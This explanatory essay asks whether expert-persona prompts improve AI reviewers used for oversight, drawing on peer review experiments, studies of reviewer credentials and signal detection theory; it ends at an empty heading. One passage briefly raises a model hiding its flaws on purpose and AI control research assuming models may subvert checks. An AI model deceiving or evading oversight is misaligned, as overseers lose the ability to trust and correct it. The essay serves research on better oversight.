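# What peer review research predicts about expert-persona prompting for AI oversight

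## The claim about expert personas and how human peer review can test it

An expert-persona prompt is an instruction that tells a language model who it is, such as "You are a world-class statistician", without telling it what to check. Developers put sentences like this at the top of prompts for many kinds of work, including AI oversight, in which AI models check the outputs, code, research or conduct of other AI systems. An AI reviewer is a language model that looks for flaws in a piece of work or judges it.

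People use models to check AI output because, according to *LLM Wardens* (2026), humans struggle to keep up with its volume and the complexity of the tasks, especially when the AI is better at the task than the person evaluating it. Some of this checking is already routine. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs an AI code reviewer on nearly every internal pull request (a proposed change to a codebase). Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, though a person still decides whether to approve the change. OpenAI's systems monitor its GPT-6 Astra model for misaligned behaviour and raise alerts, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Researchers have also proposed more formal schemes, such as having two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, but *Comprehension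 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading lab using one in production.

In its everyday form, then, AI oversight comes down to a model, a piece of work and a prompt. Suppose an AI agent has run an experiment and written it up, and a second model has the job of checking the write-up. An expert-persona prompt for that job might read:

> You are a world-class statistician with thirty years of experience reviewing for leading journals. Review this report.

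A checking instruction, which tells the reviewer what to check, might read:

> Compare every number in the abstract with the tables. Recompute each percentage from the counts. List every mismatch and where it occurs.

With the first prompt, the model has to work out what a statistician would look at. Anyone who can do arithmetic could follow the second prompt.

### Who recommends personas, and why

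The companies that make the models have done much to spread expert-persona prompting. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's advice to "assign a role", an Anthropic template for "an expert AI tax analyst" and OpenAI's "world-class Python developer". The paper also explains the reasoning behind such advice, which is that a persona is statistically associated with approaches that tend to produce correct answers. A language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Text that follows the introduction of an expert statistician probably contains better statistics than average, so introducing one at the start of a prompt should make better statistics more likely.

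An expert persona may tilt the model towards sounding like an expert without improving its answers. It may also add little if the developer has already trained the model to answer as well as it can. Lennart Meincke, one of the co-authors, told the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton that people expected a lot from personas when language models first came out but that they matter less today. His group tested personas on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found no reliable gain in accuracy on hard exam questions.

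Anthropic has softened its wording. An older Anthropic page described role prompting as the most powerful way to use a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and listed "enhanced accuracy" as its first benefit. The main example was a software contract. Without a role, the sample answer summarised the contract and found it standard, but with the role of General Counsel at a Fortune 500 company, the sample answer called the same contract grossly unfavourable and advised against signing. Anthropic commented that Claude might miss critical issues without a role.

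But both sample answers report the indemnity that the customer owes the vendor and the $500 cap on damages. The General Counsel answer adds detail and a more alarmed tone. The two answers differ on the contract's contents only in who owns the customer's modifications. The prompt with the role also included a fact missing from the other prompt, that the software was for the company's core data infrastructure, so the example cannot show the effect of the role alone.

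The current guide, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and promises less. A role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", and the sample role is a helpful coding assistant who specialises in Python. The same guide does make an accuracy claim, for a checking instruction. Anthropic advises developers to have Claude verify its answer against stated criteria before finishing, and reports that this "catches errors reliably", especially in coding and mathematics. (Claude Opus 5 is an exception. It checks its own work unprompted, and the extra instruction can make it overdo the checking.)

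Google now treats a persona as an optional component of a prompt, like tone and constraints. Its template has a blank for the persona, such as "math teacher" or "automotive expert", but its list of best practices doesn't include assigning a role. Google also tells developers to remove flattery, emotional appeals and artificial pressure, which it expects won't help current models and will often make them worse. It doesn't say whether "world-class" counts as flattery. Its sample prompts still include expert roles. One in Google's *Use system instructions* tells the model that it is a financial analysis expert and then to double-check for errors, so the prompt is partly a checking instruction.

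OpenAI's advice depends on the model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends defining the agent's role in coding tasks, and its general prompt layout starts with a section called Identity. One sample prompt for building websites opens with "You are a world class web developer" and then gives a procedure for writing a rubric and revising the work against it. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* also puts a sentence or two about the role first, but warns that personality should not replace clear goals or success criteria. For GPT-6, OpenAI treats personality as writing style and offers no advice on expert roles.

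The GPT-5.5 guide also warns that step-by-step instructions left over from older models can narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical, so a long checking instruction has risks too.

None of these guides gives measurements to support its advice on roles. Their sample prompts also tend to combine a persona with context, procedures or instructions to check, so a developer who adopts one and sees better results can't tell which part helped. A fair test has to change only the persona sentence.

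Karu Sankaralingam, a computer architecture researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and NVIDIA, has taken the idea from single prompts to a whole review process. Writing on Computer Architecture Today, the blog of the professional group SIGARCH, Sankaralingam proposed that three adversarial personas read every submitted paper before a human editor does:

- The Guardian is a deeply skeptical expert whose own work is close to the submission and whose goal is to kill the paper. It looks for flawed methods, unsupported claims and faulty logic.
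- The Synthesizer reads more generously, searches the literature and works out where the paper fits in the field.
- The Innovator cares only about novelty and hunts through papers, preprints and patents for earlier versions of the idea.

Each persona fills in a standard form, and the editor weighs the results. Sankaralingam concedes that language models make things up, but expects the clash between the personas to catch much of that, with the editor verifying the critical claims. He also expects the process to remove the bias of personal rivalries, which sits oddly with a Guardian whom the prompt casts as something very like a rival. The evidence on offer is three unedited AI reviews of one of Sankaralingam's own papers, plus a bar chart that the post itself calls meaningless. Readers can judge whether the reviews are good, but nobody counted how many of the paper's flaws they found. (A system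 called ReviewerToo has since put AI reviewers with personas to work on conference papers.)

Anthropic instead divides its code reviewer's work by what to check. It says that several agents read the same change in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue, and that a further step then filters out false positives. Sankaralingam's personas combine the two approaches, because each has both a character and a list of questions to answer.

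### Three claims in one

The advice to use expert personas for oversight contains three claims. The first is that real experts catch more flaws than other reviewers do. The second is that a prompt can give a model whatever makes experts catch more. The third is that different personas catch different flaws, so a persona panel, which pools the findings of several copies of a model with different personas, finds more than a single reviewer.

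Any of these could be true while the others are false. If people with impressive credentials are no better at finding flaws, then there is little benefit for a prompt to reproduce by imitating those credentials. If experts are better, the reason matters. An expert may know the one fact that exposes an error, may have learned to read the tables before the abstract, or may just be harder to please. A persona prompt could plausibly change which parts of a paper a model checks and how strictly it judges them, but it cannot supply a fact about statistics that the model never learned.

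The case for panels depends on how common shared misses are, meaning flaws that several reviewers all overlook. If every member of a panel misses the same flaw, adding more members of the same kind does not help. The Guardian and the Innovator could both miss the same wrong denominator in the results, even though their reviews will sound nothing alike.

### Better detection or a lower threshold

If a persona makes a model report more flaws, the model may have become better at spotting them, or it may only be criticizing more points, sound or not. To tell which happened, we need both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of real flaws that a reviewer reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound points that the reviewer reports as flaws.

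Take a document with 10 flaws and 90 sound points, and give it to the same model twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a harsh expert persona:

| | Plain prompt | Harsh expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported, of 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Sound points reported, of 90 | 9 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 22% |
| Discrimination (d′) | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |

Anyone who looks only at the detection rate will conclude that the persona worked. The last row is a measure from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how well people or machines pick a signal out of noise. The theory pictures every point in the document as raising a certain amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Sound points vary around a low average and flawed points around a higher one, each in a bell curve of the same width. The reviewer has a threshold, meaning how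 much suspicion it takes before the reviewer reports something, and reports every point above it. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells flawed points from sound ones whatever the threshold, and d′ ("d-prime") measures it as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. For the plain prompt, z(0.40) − z(0.10) is −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.0. For the harsh prompt, z(0.60) − z(0.22) is 0.25 − (−0.76), which is also about 1.0.

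The harsh persona did not make the model better at telling flaws from sound points. It lowered the threshold for reporting a flaw from 1.28 to 0.76 standard deviations above the average sound point. The model found two more flaws but raised eleven more false alarms, so the share of correct reports fell from 4 of 13 to 6 of 26. According to the theory, the plain prompt could have produced the same result if it had also asked the model to report anything doubtful. If the persona had raised detections to 6 while false alarms stayed at 9, d′ would have been about 1.5, a real improvement.

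A prompt can also move the threshold in the other direction. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns developers about review prompts that contain phrases like "be conservative" or "don't nitpick". Given such a prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 may examine the code just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but leave out the ones it considers too minor. The measured detection rate can then fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs. Anthropic recommends asking for every issue, including uncertain ones, with a confidence level and a severity for each, and leaving the filtering to a later step. A low threshold is the right choice when a missed flaw does far more harm than a false alarm, but a prompt can set one without a persona.

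The same caution applies to the rise from 16% to 54% in pull requests with substantive comments. Either a sharper reviewer or one with a lower threshold for commenting would produce a rise like that. The figures don't include how many bugs the reviewer missed.

With only ten flaws, d′ is a rough estimate. Catching one more or one fewer flaw under the harsh prompt would have changed it to 1.3 or 0.8. Real documents also don't come divided into a fixed number of sound points, so researchers often count false alarms per document, or the share of reported flaws that turn out to be real, and d′ can't be calculated from these. Even so, researchers need some measure of false alarms alongside the detection rate before they can credit a persona with finding more.

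### Why peer review, and where the comparison breaks down

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to researchers in the field, who report its problems and advise whether to publish it. An editor or committee then decides. The reviewers' position is similar to an AI reviewer's, because they look for flaws in work they did not do and usually have little more than the manuscript to go on.

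Researchers have also been running experiments on peer review for decades. Some gave reviewers manuscripts with planted errors and counted how many they found. Others compared the quality of reviews with the reviewers' credentials, the visible markers of expertise such as rank, degree or a seat on an editorial board. Most manuscripts go to more than one reviewer, so researchers can also see how much the reviews overlap. In some trials, only some reviewers got a checklist or a special role, which is about as close as research on people comes to comparing prompts.

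None of this carries over to models automatically. A professor of statistics has read thousands of analyses and made plenty of mistakes over years of practice. The prompt "You are a professor" supplies the title without that practice, so it might not help a model even if professors do catch more errors than students. A negative result in people is more informative. If reviewers with the real title and years of practice are no better at detecting errors, there is less reason to expect much from the title alone.

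There is still some reason to expect a persona to help a model, because the model may already have knowledge that a human reviewer lacks. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, Basil and colleagues report that people with doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled non-experts with unrestricted access to the web scored 34%. Telling the non-experts to act like experts would not close that gap, because they lack the knowledge. A model may have been trained on the relevant textbooks, whatever persona it is given. A persona might then lead it to use knowledge it already has, which could never work for the non-experts. But the model might already make full use of that knowledge without a persona, which would make the persona redundant. Experiments on people cannot show which of these is true.

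Two human reviewers also have different educations and blind spots, while two copies of one model have the same training whatever personas they are given. A persona panel would therefore probably gain less than findings about how rarely human reviewers overlap would suggest.

Manuscript authors mostly make honest mistakes, and planting errors in medical manuscripts doesn't test whether reviewers can catch someone who is trying to evade them. AI oversight may have to deal with a model that hides its flaws on purpose. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a separate line of work, known as AI control, that assumes models may try to subvert the checks on them.

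## Planted errors at two medical journals

Researchers have tested reviewers at two medical journals, the BMJ (formerly the British Medical Journal) and the Annals of Emergency Medicine, by planting errors in manuscripts. Nobody has a full list of the flaws in an ordinary manuscript, so researchers can't measure how much its reviewers missed. Planting errors gives them a known set of flaws to check the reviews against.

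### Nine major errors in each paper

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training improves reviewers' work. They randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package sent by post, or no training. Every reviewer was to read the same three papers: one before the training, another two to three months after it, and the last about six months after that. The papers were published reports of randomized trials on the organisation of clinical work. Their topics, such as medical records, concern every branch of medicine, so few reviewers would lack the knowledge to judge them. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper.

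*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), a later analysis by the same group, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). These were reviewers for a leading journal, and the researchers considered the papers poor enough to reject. The later averages may overstate the reviewers' ability, since weaker reviewers tended to drop out. Those who stopped after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

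The number of errors found also varied a good deal between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same independent chance of catching each error, luck would have produced a standard deviation of no more than about 1.4 (the square root of 9 × 0.29 × 0.71). So reviewers must have differed in skill, effort or how much they wrote down. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026), describing what appears to be the same trial, reports that nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none.

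### Which errors reviewers caught

In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomization more often than any other error. In a randomized trial, chance alone should decide which participants get which treatment. If the researchers can foresee or influence the assignment, they may steer healthier patients into one group, and a difference in the results may then have nothing to do with the treatment. Reviewers of trials routinely look for this error, and it is serious enough to invalidate a trial.

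Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch errors in the context of a study, such as running a trial that earlier research had already made unnecessary. A reviewer could read the methods section line by line and still miss this kind of error.

Reviewers for the Annals of Emergency Medicine missed something more basic. Baxt and colleagues (1998) invented a trial of a migraine treatment and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in the manuscript. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* (Lippert, Callaham and Lo, 2011) reports that 68% of the reviewers did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions. Comparing the conclusions with the results takes little specialist knowledge of migraine, but these reviewers either didn't make the comparison or didn't see the mismatch when they did.

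### What a day of training changed

On the second paper, trained reviewers found up to one more major error than untrained ones.

| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper, of 9 | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper, of 9 | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Reviewers who recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

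By the third paper, the advantage had shrunk to about half an error for the workshop and two thirds of an error for the package. Neither difference was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and the number of comparisons. The trained reviewers' averages rose a little, but the untrained group's rose more, perhaps because the third paper was easier or because practice helped. Training may still have a small lasting benefit, and a Cochrane review of similar trials also concludes that it may slightly improve error detection.

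Even at their best, the trained reviewers missed almost two thirds of the major errors. Editors also scored each review's quality from 1 to 5. On the second paper, the package raised the score by 0.29 and the workshop raised it by 0.16. Both gains were below the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. About four in five people who took either kind of training had expected their reviews to improve.

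The package's effect on verdicts lasted longer. On the third paper, 91% of the reviewers who had received it recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group, about the same gap as before. All the papers deserved rejection, so this counts as an improvement. But reviewers who had only become stricter would have produced the same figures, and the trial included no sound paper to test whether they had become too strict.

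### Does strictness find errors?

Strict reviewers did find more errors. For each paper, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported the biased randomization, compared with under 40% of the others. The obvious explanation is that finding a fatal flaw leads a reviewer to reject. But a reviewer already inclined to reject may also search harder for flaws or write down more of them. Or careful reading could make reviewers more likely both to find the flaw and to recommend rejection.

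Finding the biased randomization, the flaw that reviewers notice most, can't explain all the rejections. Suppose that 70 of 100 reviewers recommend rejection, roughly the rate for the first paper, and that exactly 60% of those 70 and 40% of the other 30 report this flaw. Then 42 rejecters and 12 others report it, and 46 reviewers don't. Of those 46, 28 still recommend rejection, so a reviewer can evidently reach the right verdict without reporting the flaw.

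An earlier experiment at the BMJ, by Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), came close to testing whether strictness itself raises detection. They planted eight weaknesses in a paper that had already been reviewed and accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. Some reviewers saw the authors' names and some did not, and some had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two weaknesses, with no significant difference between the groups. Yet reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names had half the odds of recommending rejection. They were more lenient but found about as many errors, which suggests that a harsher verdict doesn't require a closer reading. The estimate is imprecise, however. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.3 to 1.0, and 1.0 would mean no difference in verdicts.

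A later experiment with orthopaedic reviewers suggests the opposite. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the surgeon Seth Leopold and colleagues planted five subtle errors in a manuscript and gave it to more than 200 reviewers. Some got a version in which the treatment made a difference and others got one in which it didn't, but the methods sections were identical. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one, and were less willing to recommend the no-difference version for publication. Disappointment with a result may lead reviewers to recheck the methods for mistakes. It may equally make them more willing to report doubts they would otherwise have kept to themselves, which would lower their threshold for reporting errors without making them better at telling real errors from sound work.

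### How far the objections go

These experiments count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, so reviewers may have noticed some of the errors counted as missed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was among the reviewers who received the paper with eight planted weaknesses, unaware that it was a test. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Greenhalgh recalls telling the BMJ that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three of them and offering a fuller review on request. The journal never asked for one. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may also have stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper.

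Early stopping can't explain most of the misses, though. Judging by their verdicts, reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had found no fatal flaw to stop at, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. *The Peer Review Process* reports that no reviewer in the experiment by Godlee and colleagues found more than five of the eight weaknesses. How much an omission matters depends on what the review is for. Three fatal flaws are enough for an editor who only has to decide whether to publish, but a developer who wants to correct an AI agent's report needs the full list.

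Taking part in an experiment could also change how people read. Schroter's reviewers knew the papers were part of a study, and they worked unpaid. Some traced a test paper to the published original and then either assumed it must be good or searched harder because they suspected sabotage. Godlee and colleagues could check for this effect because one of their groups received the manuscript in the journal's usual way and did not know about the study. That group did not perform significantly differently from the rest.

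The planted errors were less realistic. BMJ reviewers don't usually see papers this bad, and a flaw inserted by a researcher may be easier or harder to spot than an author's genuine mistake. Still, readers have done badly on other material too. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that mentions 260 readers who missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, though those readers were not necessarily qualified reviewers.

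Putting nine major errors in one paper also makes it easier for reviewers to reach the right verdict. A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of catching each error has a 96% chance of catching at least one of the nine. If the paper had only one major error, the same reviewer would miss it 70% of the time.

For persona prompts, the most serious gap is that these experiments report no false alarm rates. If reviewers wrongly criticize 1% of sound points, a detection rate of 29% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8, which would mean they are fairly good at recognising flaws but very reluctant to report them. If they wrongly criticize 10%, d′ is only about 0.7, which would mean they are poor at telling flawed points from sound ones. The benefit of training is just as ambiguous. Reviewers given the self-taught package detected 35% of errors in the second paper, against 24% without training. Lowering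 the threshold for reporting a flaw by a third of a standard deviation would produce that increase without improving discrimination, and would raise a false alarm rate of, say, 10% to 17%.

False alarm rates would help to show what to do about the planted errors that went unreported, though they would not change the finding that most did. Asking reviewers to mention every doubt would help much more if they had noticed the errors and kept quiet than if they had never noticed them.

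None of these experiments compared the reviewers with people outside medicine, who might well have found even fewer errors. The results show that experts miss many errors, but we can't tell from them how much expertise helped.

### Prediction for persona prompts

Experts don't always check thoroughly. If an expert persona makes a model resemble a typical expert reviewer, the model should still miss most planted errors, perhaps two thirds of the major ones. It should do better on familiar design flaws such as biased randomization than on conclusions that the results don't support. It may also judge papers more harshly without catching correspondingly more errors. If a model already catches more than a third of the major errors without a persona, imitating these reviewers faithfully would make it catch fewer.

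## Which credentials predict a good reviewer

Some reviewers in these experiments found several times as many planted errors as others. An editor trying to identify the good ones in advance would naturally look at their CVs. Choosing reviewers this way, like writing an expert-persona prompt, relies on the assumption that people with impressive titles review better than people without them.

### A survey of 306 reviewers

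*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) tested that assumption at the Annals of Emergency Medicine, the journal whose reviewers had read the invented migraine trial. For more than fifteen years, its editors had scored every review from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 meant unsatisfactory, 3 satisfactory, 4 superior and 5 outstanding. The researchers surveyed 430 regular reviewers about their training and experience and got usable answers from 306. They then compared the answers with the scores of the 2,856 reviews that those 306 reviewers wrote, on 1,484 manuscripts, between 2002 and 2005.

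About 61% of the reviewers were associate or full professors, 57% had formal training in critical appraisal (judging the methods and evidence of published research), and 31% had a degree in epidemiology or statistics. About 40% sat on a journal's editorial board, and 62% had been the principal investigator on a grant.

Callaham and Tercier made two comparisons. One separated acceptable reviews (3 to 5) from unacceptable ones (1 or 2). The other left out the unacceptable reviews and separated the excellent (4 or 5) from the merely satisfactory (3). After adjustment for the other characteristics, academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a grant predicted nothing in either comparison. Four characteristics did predict something, one of them in an unexpected direction:

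| Odds ratio, after adjustment | Acceptable rather than unacceptable | Excellent rather than satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Works in a university-run hospital | 1.85 | 1.42 |
| Has reviewed grant applications | 1.89 | no significant effect |
| Sits on an editorial board | no significant effect | 1.79 |
| Has served on an institutional review board | 0.60 | 0.72 |

An odds ratio of 1.85 means the odds of an acceptable review were 1.85 times as high for reviewers in university hospitals as for those in other teaching environments. It's not clear why members of institutional review boards, which vet the ethics of research on people, wrote worse reviews. Callaham and Tercier's analysis didn't support their suspicion that these members were simply more senior.

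The study's abstract also lists relative youth as a significant predictor. In the results, however, reviewers within ten years of finishing their training did better only before the study adjusted for other characteristics.

### Why the credentials were little better than a coin toss

Odds ratios approaching 2 are less useful to an editor than they sound, because only 189 of the 2,856 reviews (6.6%) were unacceptable. If 57% of the reviews came from university hospitals, as 57% of the reviewers did, an odds ratio of 1.85 implies that about 5% of those reviews were unacceptable, compared with about 9% of the rest. An editor who used only reviewers from university hospitals would lose 43% of the pool and avoid fewer than two unacceptable reviews in every hundred.

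To measure how well all the characteristics together predicted review quality, Callaham and Tercier calculated the area under the curve. The curve plots a statistical model's detection rate against its false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the share of randomly chosen pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable review, that the model sorts correctly using only the reviewers' credentials. Ties count as half. A model that always sorts correctly scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5.

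The credentials had an area under the ROC curve of 0.52 for telling acceptable from unacceptable reviews and 0.53 for telling excellent from satisfactory ones. Given 100 pairs of one better and one worse review, an editor using the whole survey would pick the better review about two or three more times than by chance. An area of 0.53 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1, while the AI reviewer in the worked example at the start has a d′ of 1.0, which corresponds to an area of 0.76.

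These areas look low even for the odds ratios in the table. On the rough figures above, the type of hospital alone should give an area of about 0.58, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. But even with an area of 0.6, the editor would choose wrongly in four pairs out of ten.

### Seniority, youth and statistics in earlier studies

Callaham and Tercier found only four earlier studies of the question, all based on editors' ratings. None found that seniority helps. Stossel (1985) compared a year of reviews at the Journal of Clinical Investigation with the reviewers' academic rank and reputation as leaders in their field. Reviewers with both high rank and a strong reputation had the lowest proportion of good reviews and were the most likely to refuse to review.

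*The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews* (Evans, McNutt and Fletcher, 1993) found that 51% of assistant professors and fellows produced good reviews for the Journal of General Internal Medicine, compared with 39% of associate professors and 37% of full professors. With only 201 reviewers, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.11). At the BMJ, Black and colleagues (1998) found no association between review quality and academic appointment, publication experience or editorial board membership. Kliewer and colleagues (2005) also found no association between review quality and academic rank at a radiology journal.

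Younger reviewers did better in three of the four studies. Evans and Black both found an advantage for reviewers under 40, while Kliewer found that scores dropped most at around 60. In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, a letter responding to Callaham and Tercier, Kulstad (2007) suggested that younger people might simply have more time for a review, which their study hadn't measured.

The evidence that spending more time on a review makes it better is weak. In the study by Evans and colleagues, reviewers who spent longer wrote better reviews, but the association disappeared after adjustment for other characteristics. Callaham and Tercier report that Black's group found that time spent had no predictive value in their regression. Both findings concern differences between reviewers, so they don't show that a given reviewer would do just as well in half the time.

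Ageing, or something that comes with it, may lower the quality of reviews. The article *Peer Review* describes a 14-year study by Callaham and McCulloch (2011) that followed individual reviewers and found that most scored lower over time. The proposed reasons included cognitive changes, competing priorities and editors' rising expectations.

Training in statistics or epidemiology is a more plausible predictor than rank, because it teaches people to spot the kinds of errors that researchers plant in methods sections. Black's group found that reviewers with such training wrote better reviews. Evans and colleagues found the same for training in clinical research, but only before adjustment. Callaham and Tercier, who counted only people with a degree in the subject, found a weak trend for acceptable reviews (p = 0.09) and none for excellent ones. *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007), an editorial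 in the journal that published their study, noted the conflict with Black's result and called the study's conclusions "somewhat alarming".

Even where youth and statistical training predicted review quality, they predicted it only weakly. According to Callaham and Tercier, the two together explained only 2% of the variance in Black's ratings. The rest came from other sources, including differences between manuscripts, editors and days.

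Evans and colleagues calculated that a reviewer who was under 40, came from a top institution, was well known to the editor and couldn't see the authors' names had an 87% chance of writing a good review, compared with 7% for a reviewer with none of these characteristics. But only 4% of the reviewers had all four, and two of the four aren't credentials. The trial, reported in *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), randomly assigned whether reviewers could see the authors' names, and hiding them raised average quality from 3.1 to 3.5 on a 5-point scale. An editor may also know some reviewers well because they have written good reviews before, so this characteristic may partly reflect past performance.

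### Ratings and the errors reviewers catch

An editor might rate a polite, well-organised review highly even though it misses a fatal flaw. Callaham, Baxt and colleagues (1998) checked editors' ratings at the Annals of Emergency Medicine against planted errors in *Reliability of editors' subjective quality ratings of peer reviews of manuscripts*. They collected ratings of 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers over three and a half years, and 124 of these reviewers had also reviewed a fictitious manuscript with known flaws.

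Reviewers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported in the fictitious manuscript, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones. The ratings therefore account for about 28% of the variation in flaws reported, which is respectable for a test that used a single manuscript. This makes a record of rated reviews a far more promising guide to error detection than anything on a CV has been to the ratings.

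Callaham and colleagues also tested two measures that an editor might use instead of rating every review: how often a reviewer recommended acceptance, and how often the recommendation matched the editor's final decision. Both correlated poorly with the ratings and with reviewers' ability to detect flaws.

A single rating doesn't reveal much about a reviewer either. Callaham and colleagues attributed 20% of the variation in ratings to the reviewer. If that is right, the ratings of two separate reviews by the same person should have a correlation of only about 0.2, while the averages of two sets of ten should have a correlation of about 0.7. (The study reports an intraclass correlation of 0.44, which statisticians would normally read as 44% of the variation. On that reading, fewer reviews would be enough.)

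Callaham (2007) wrote that good reviewers on average continue to write good reviews for many years, but that a modest proportion deteriorate. He was replying to García-Doval (2007), who had asked, in another letter about the 2007 study, whether one good review predicts the next. The journal had retired some reviewers whose scores fell steadily after years of reliable work. Callaham recommended looking at every reviewer's ratings about once a year.

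### Could selection hide the value of credentials?

The journal in the 2007 study stops using reviewers who regularly score 1 or 2, and it had already dropped the worst before the study began. Among the reviewers who remain, a credential can look useless even if it would help an editor choose from all possible applicants. The journal may also have kept reviewers with modest credentials only if they were unusually good, while giving eminent ones the benefit of the doubt, which would hide a real advantage of eminence.

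Selection probably doesn't explain everything, because the remaining reviewers still differed a good deal in credentials and performance. At the same journal, under the same rating system, reviewers differed enough that their ratings correlated with the number of flaws they found. If rank or editorial board membership mattered nearly as much as past performance, some effect should have appeared.

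Like the experiments with planted errors, though, the study provides little evidence about people outside the field. Nearly everyone in it was an experienced doctor, and editors chose reviewers partly for how well their expertise matched the manuscript. The study therefore compares experts with stronger and weaker credentials who were roughly suited to the paper.

None of the five studies also tested directly whether reviewers' credentials predict how many planted errors they catch. Credentials barely predict editors' ratings of reviewers, and those ratings partly predict how many flaws a reviewer reports, but this doesn't show that credentials barely predict the number of flaws reported. A statistician, for example, might catch an error in the analysis that the editor doesn't notice and gives no credit for.

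The correlation between editors' ratings and the number of planted flaws reported could also arise because some reviewers are quicker to call something a flaw. They would report more of the planted flaws, and editors may mistake their longer lists for thoroughness, even if these reviewers are no better at telling real flaws from sound work.

Researchers can't assign professorships at random, so all the evidence on credentials comes from comparing people who also differ in other ways. In his 2026 review of randomized experiments on live peer review, Kevin Boudreau says that causal research on the whole system is limited.

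### Choosing reviewers by a test review

Computer scientists have tried selecting new reviewers by the quality of a trial review. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues recruited students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities, and asked each to review one machine learning paper that had no public reviews. They received 134 reviews. The papers' authors and the research team judged most of these, without seeing the candidates' experience, and the team invited the 52 candidates with the best reviews to review for ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference.

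This selection gives a small test of credentials among people whom no editor had already screened as reviewers. Of the 134 candidates, 36% had reviewed before, compared with 37% of the 52 winners. ICML required ordinary volunteers to have at least two papers at top venues and some reviewing experience at a top conference. Only 13% of the candidates and 12% of the winners met both requirements, so applying them here would have excluded most of the people who wrote the best reviews. Slightly more of the winners had published something, at 77% against 72% of all candidates.

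At the conference, senior researchers who oversaw the reviewing rated each review from 1 (failed to meet expectations) to 3 (exceeded them), without knowing which reviewers came from the experiment. The novices averaged 2.26, compared with 2.11 for reviewers the conference had invited, mostly for their experience or past performance, and 2.02 for the volunteers. The novices rated their own expertise below that of the other reviewers, and they gave papers about the same scores as the others did.

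The comparison favoured the novices in several ways. They each had three papers to review, while the others averaged 5.4, and the papers matched their interests more closely. They also had a mentor and got extra reminders. Their reviews were about two thirds longer, and Stelmakh and colleagues warn that the raters may have rewarded length. Being new to reviewing may also have helped, since first-time reviewers at NeurIPS 2020, another machine learning conference, got better ratings than experienced ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that novices find more errors than experts, and it did not include a count of planted errors found. But it shows that people without the usual credentials can write reviews that senior researchers rate at least as highly, if they are selected by their work and given support.

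*Impact of a Mentored Peer-Review Program on the Sponsoring Journal* (Love, Way and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in the same direction from emergency medicine. It compared reviews that faculty members wrote alone with reviews that doctors in specialist training wrote with the head of their training programme. Editors who didn't know which reviews had a mentor gave the joint reviews an average of 4.13 out of 5 and the faculty reviews 3.33. Each joint review had two authors, one of them senior, so this difference is weak evidence about credentials.

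Graduates of the programme who went on to review alone are a fairer comparison. They averaged 3.61, not significantly different from the faculty, although they were only a year or two out of training. However, they had practised reviewing, and only about a third of all graduates continued reviewing, perhaps the keenest.

### Prediction for persona prompts

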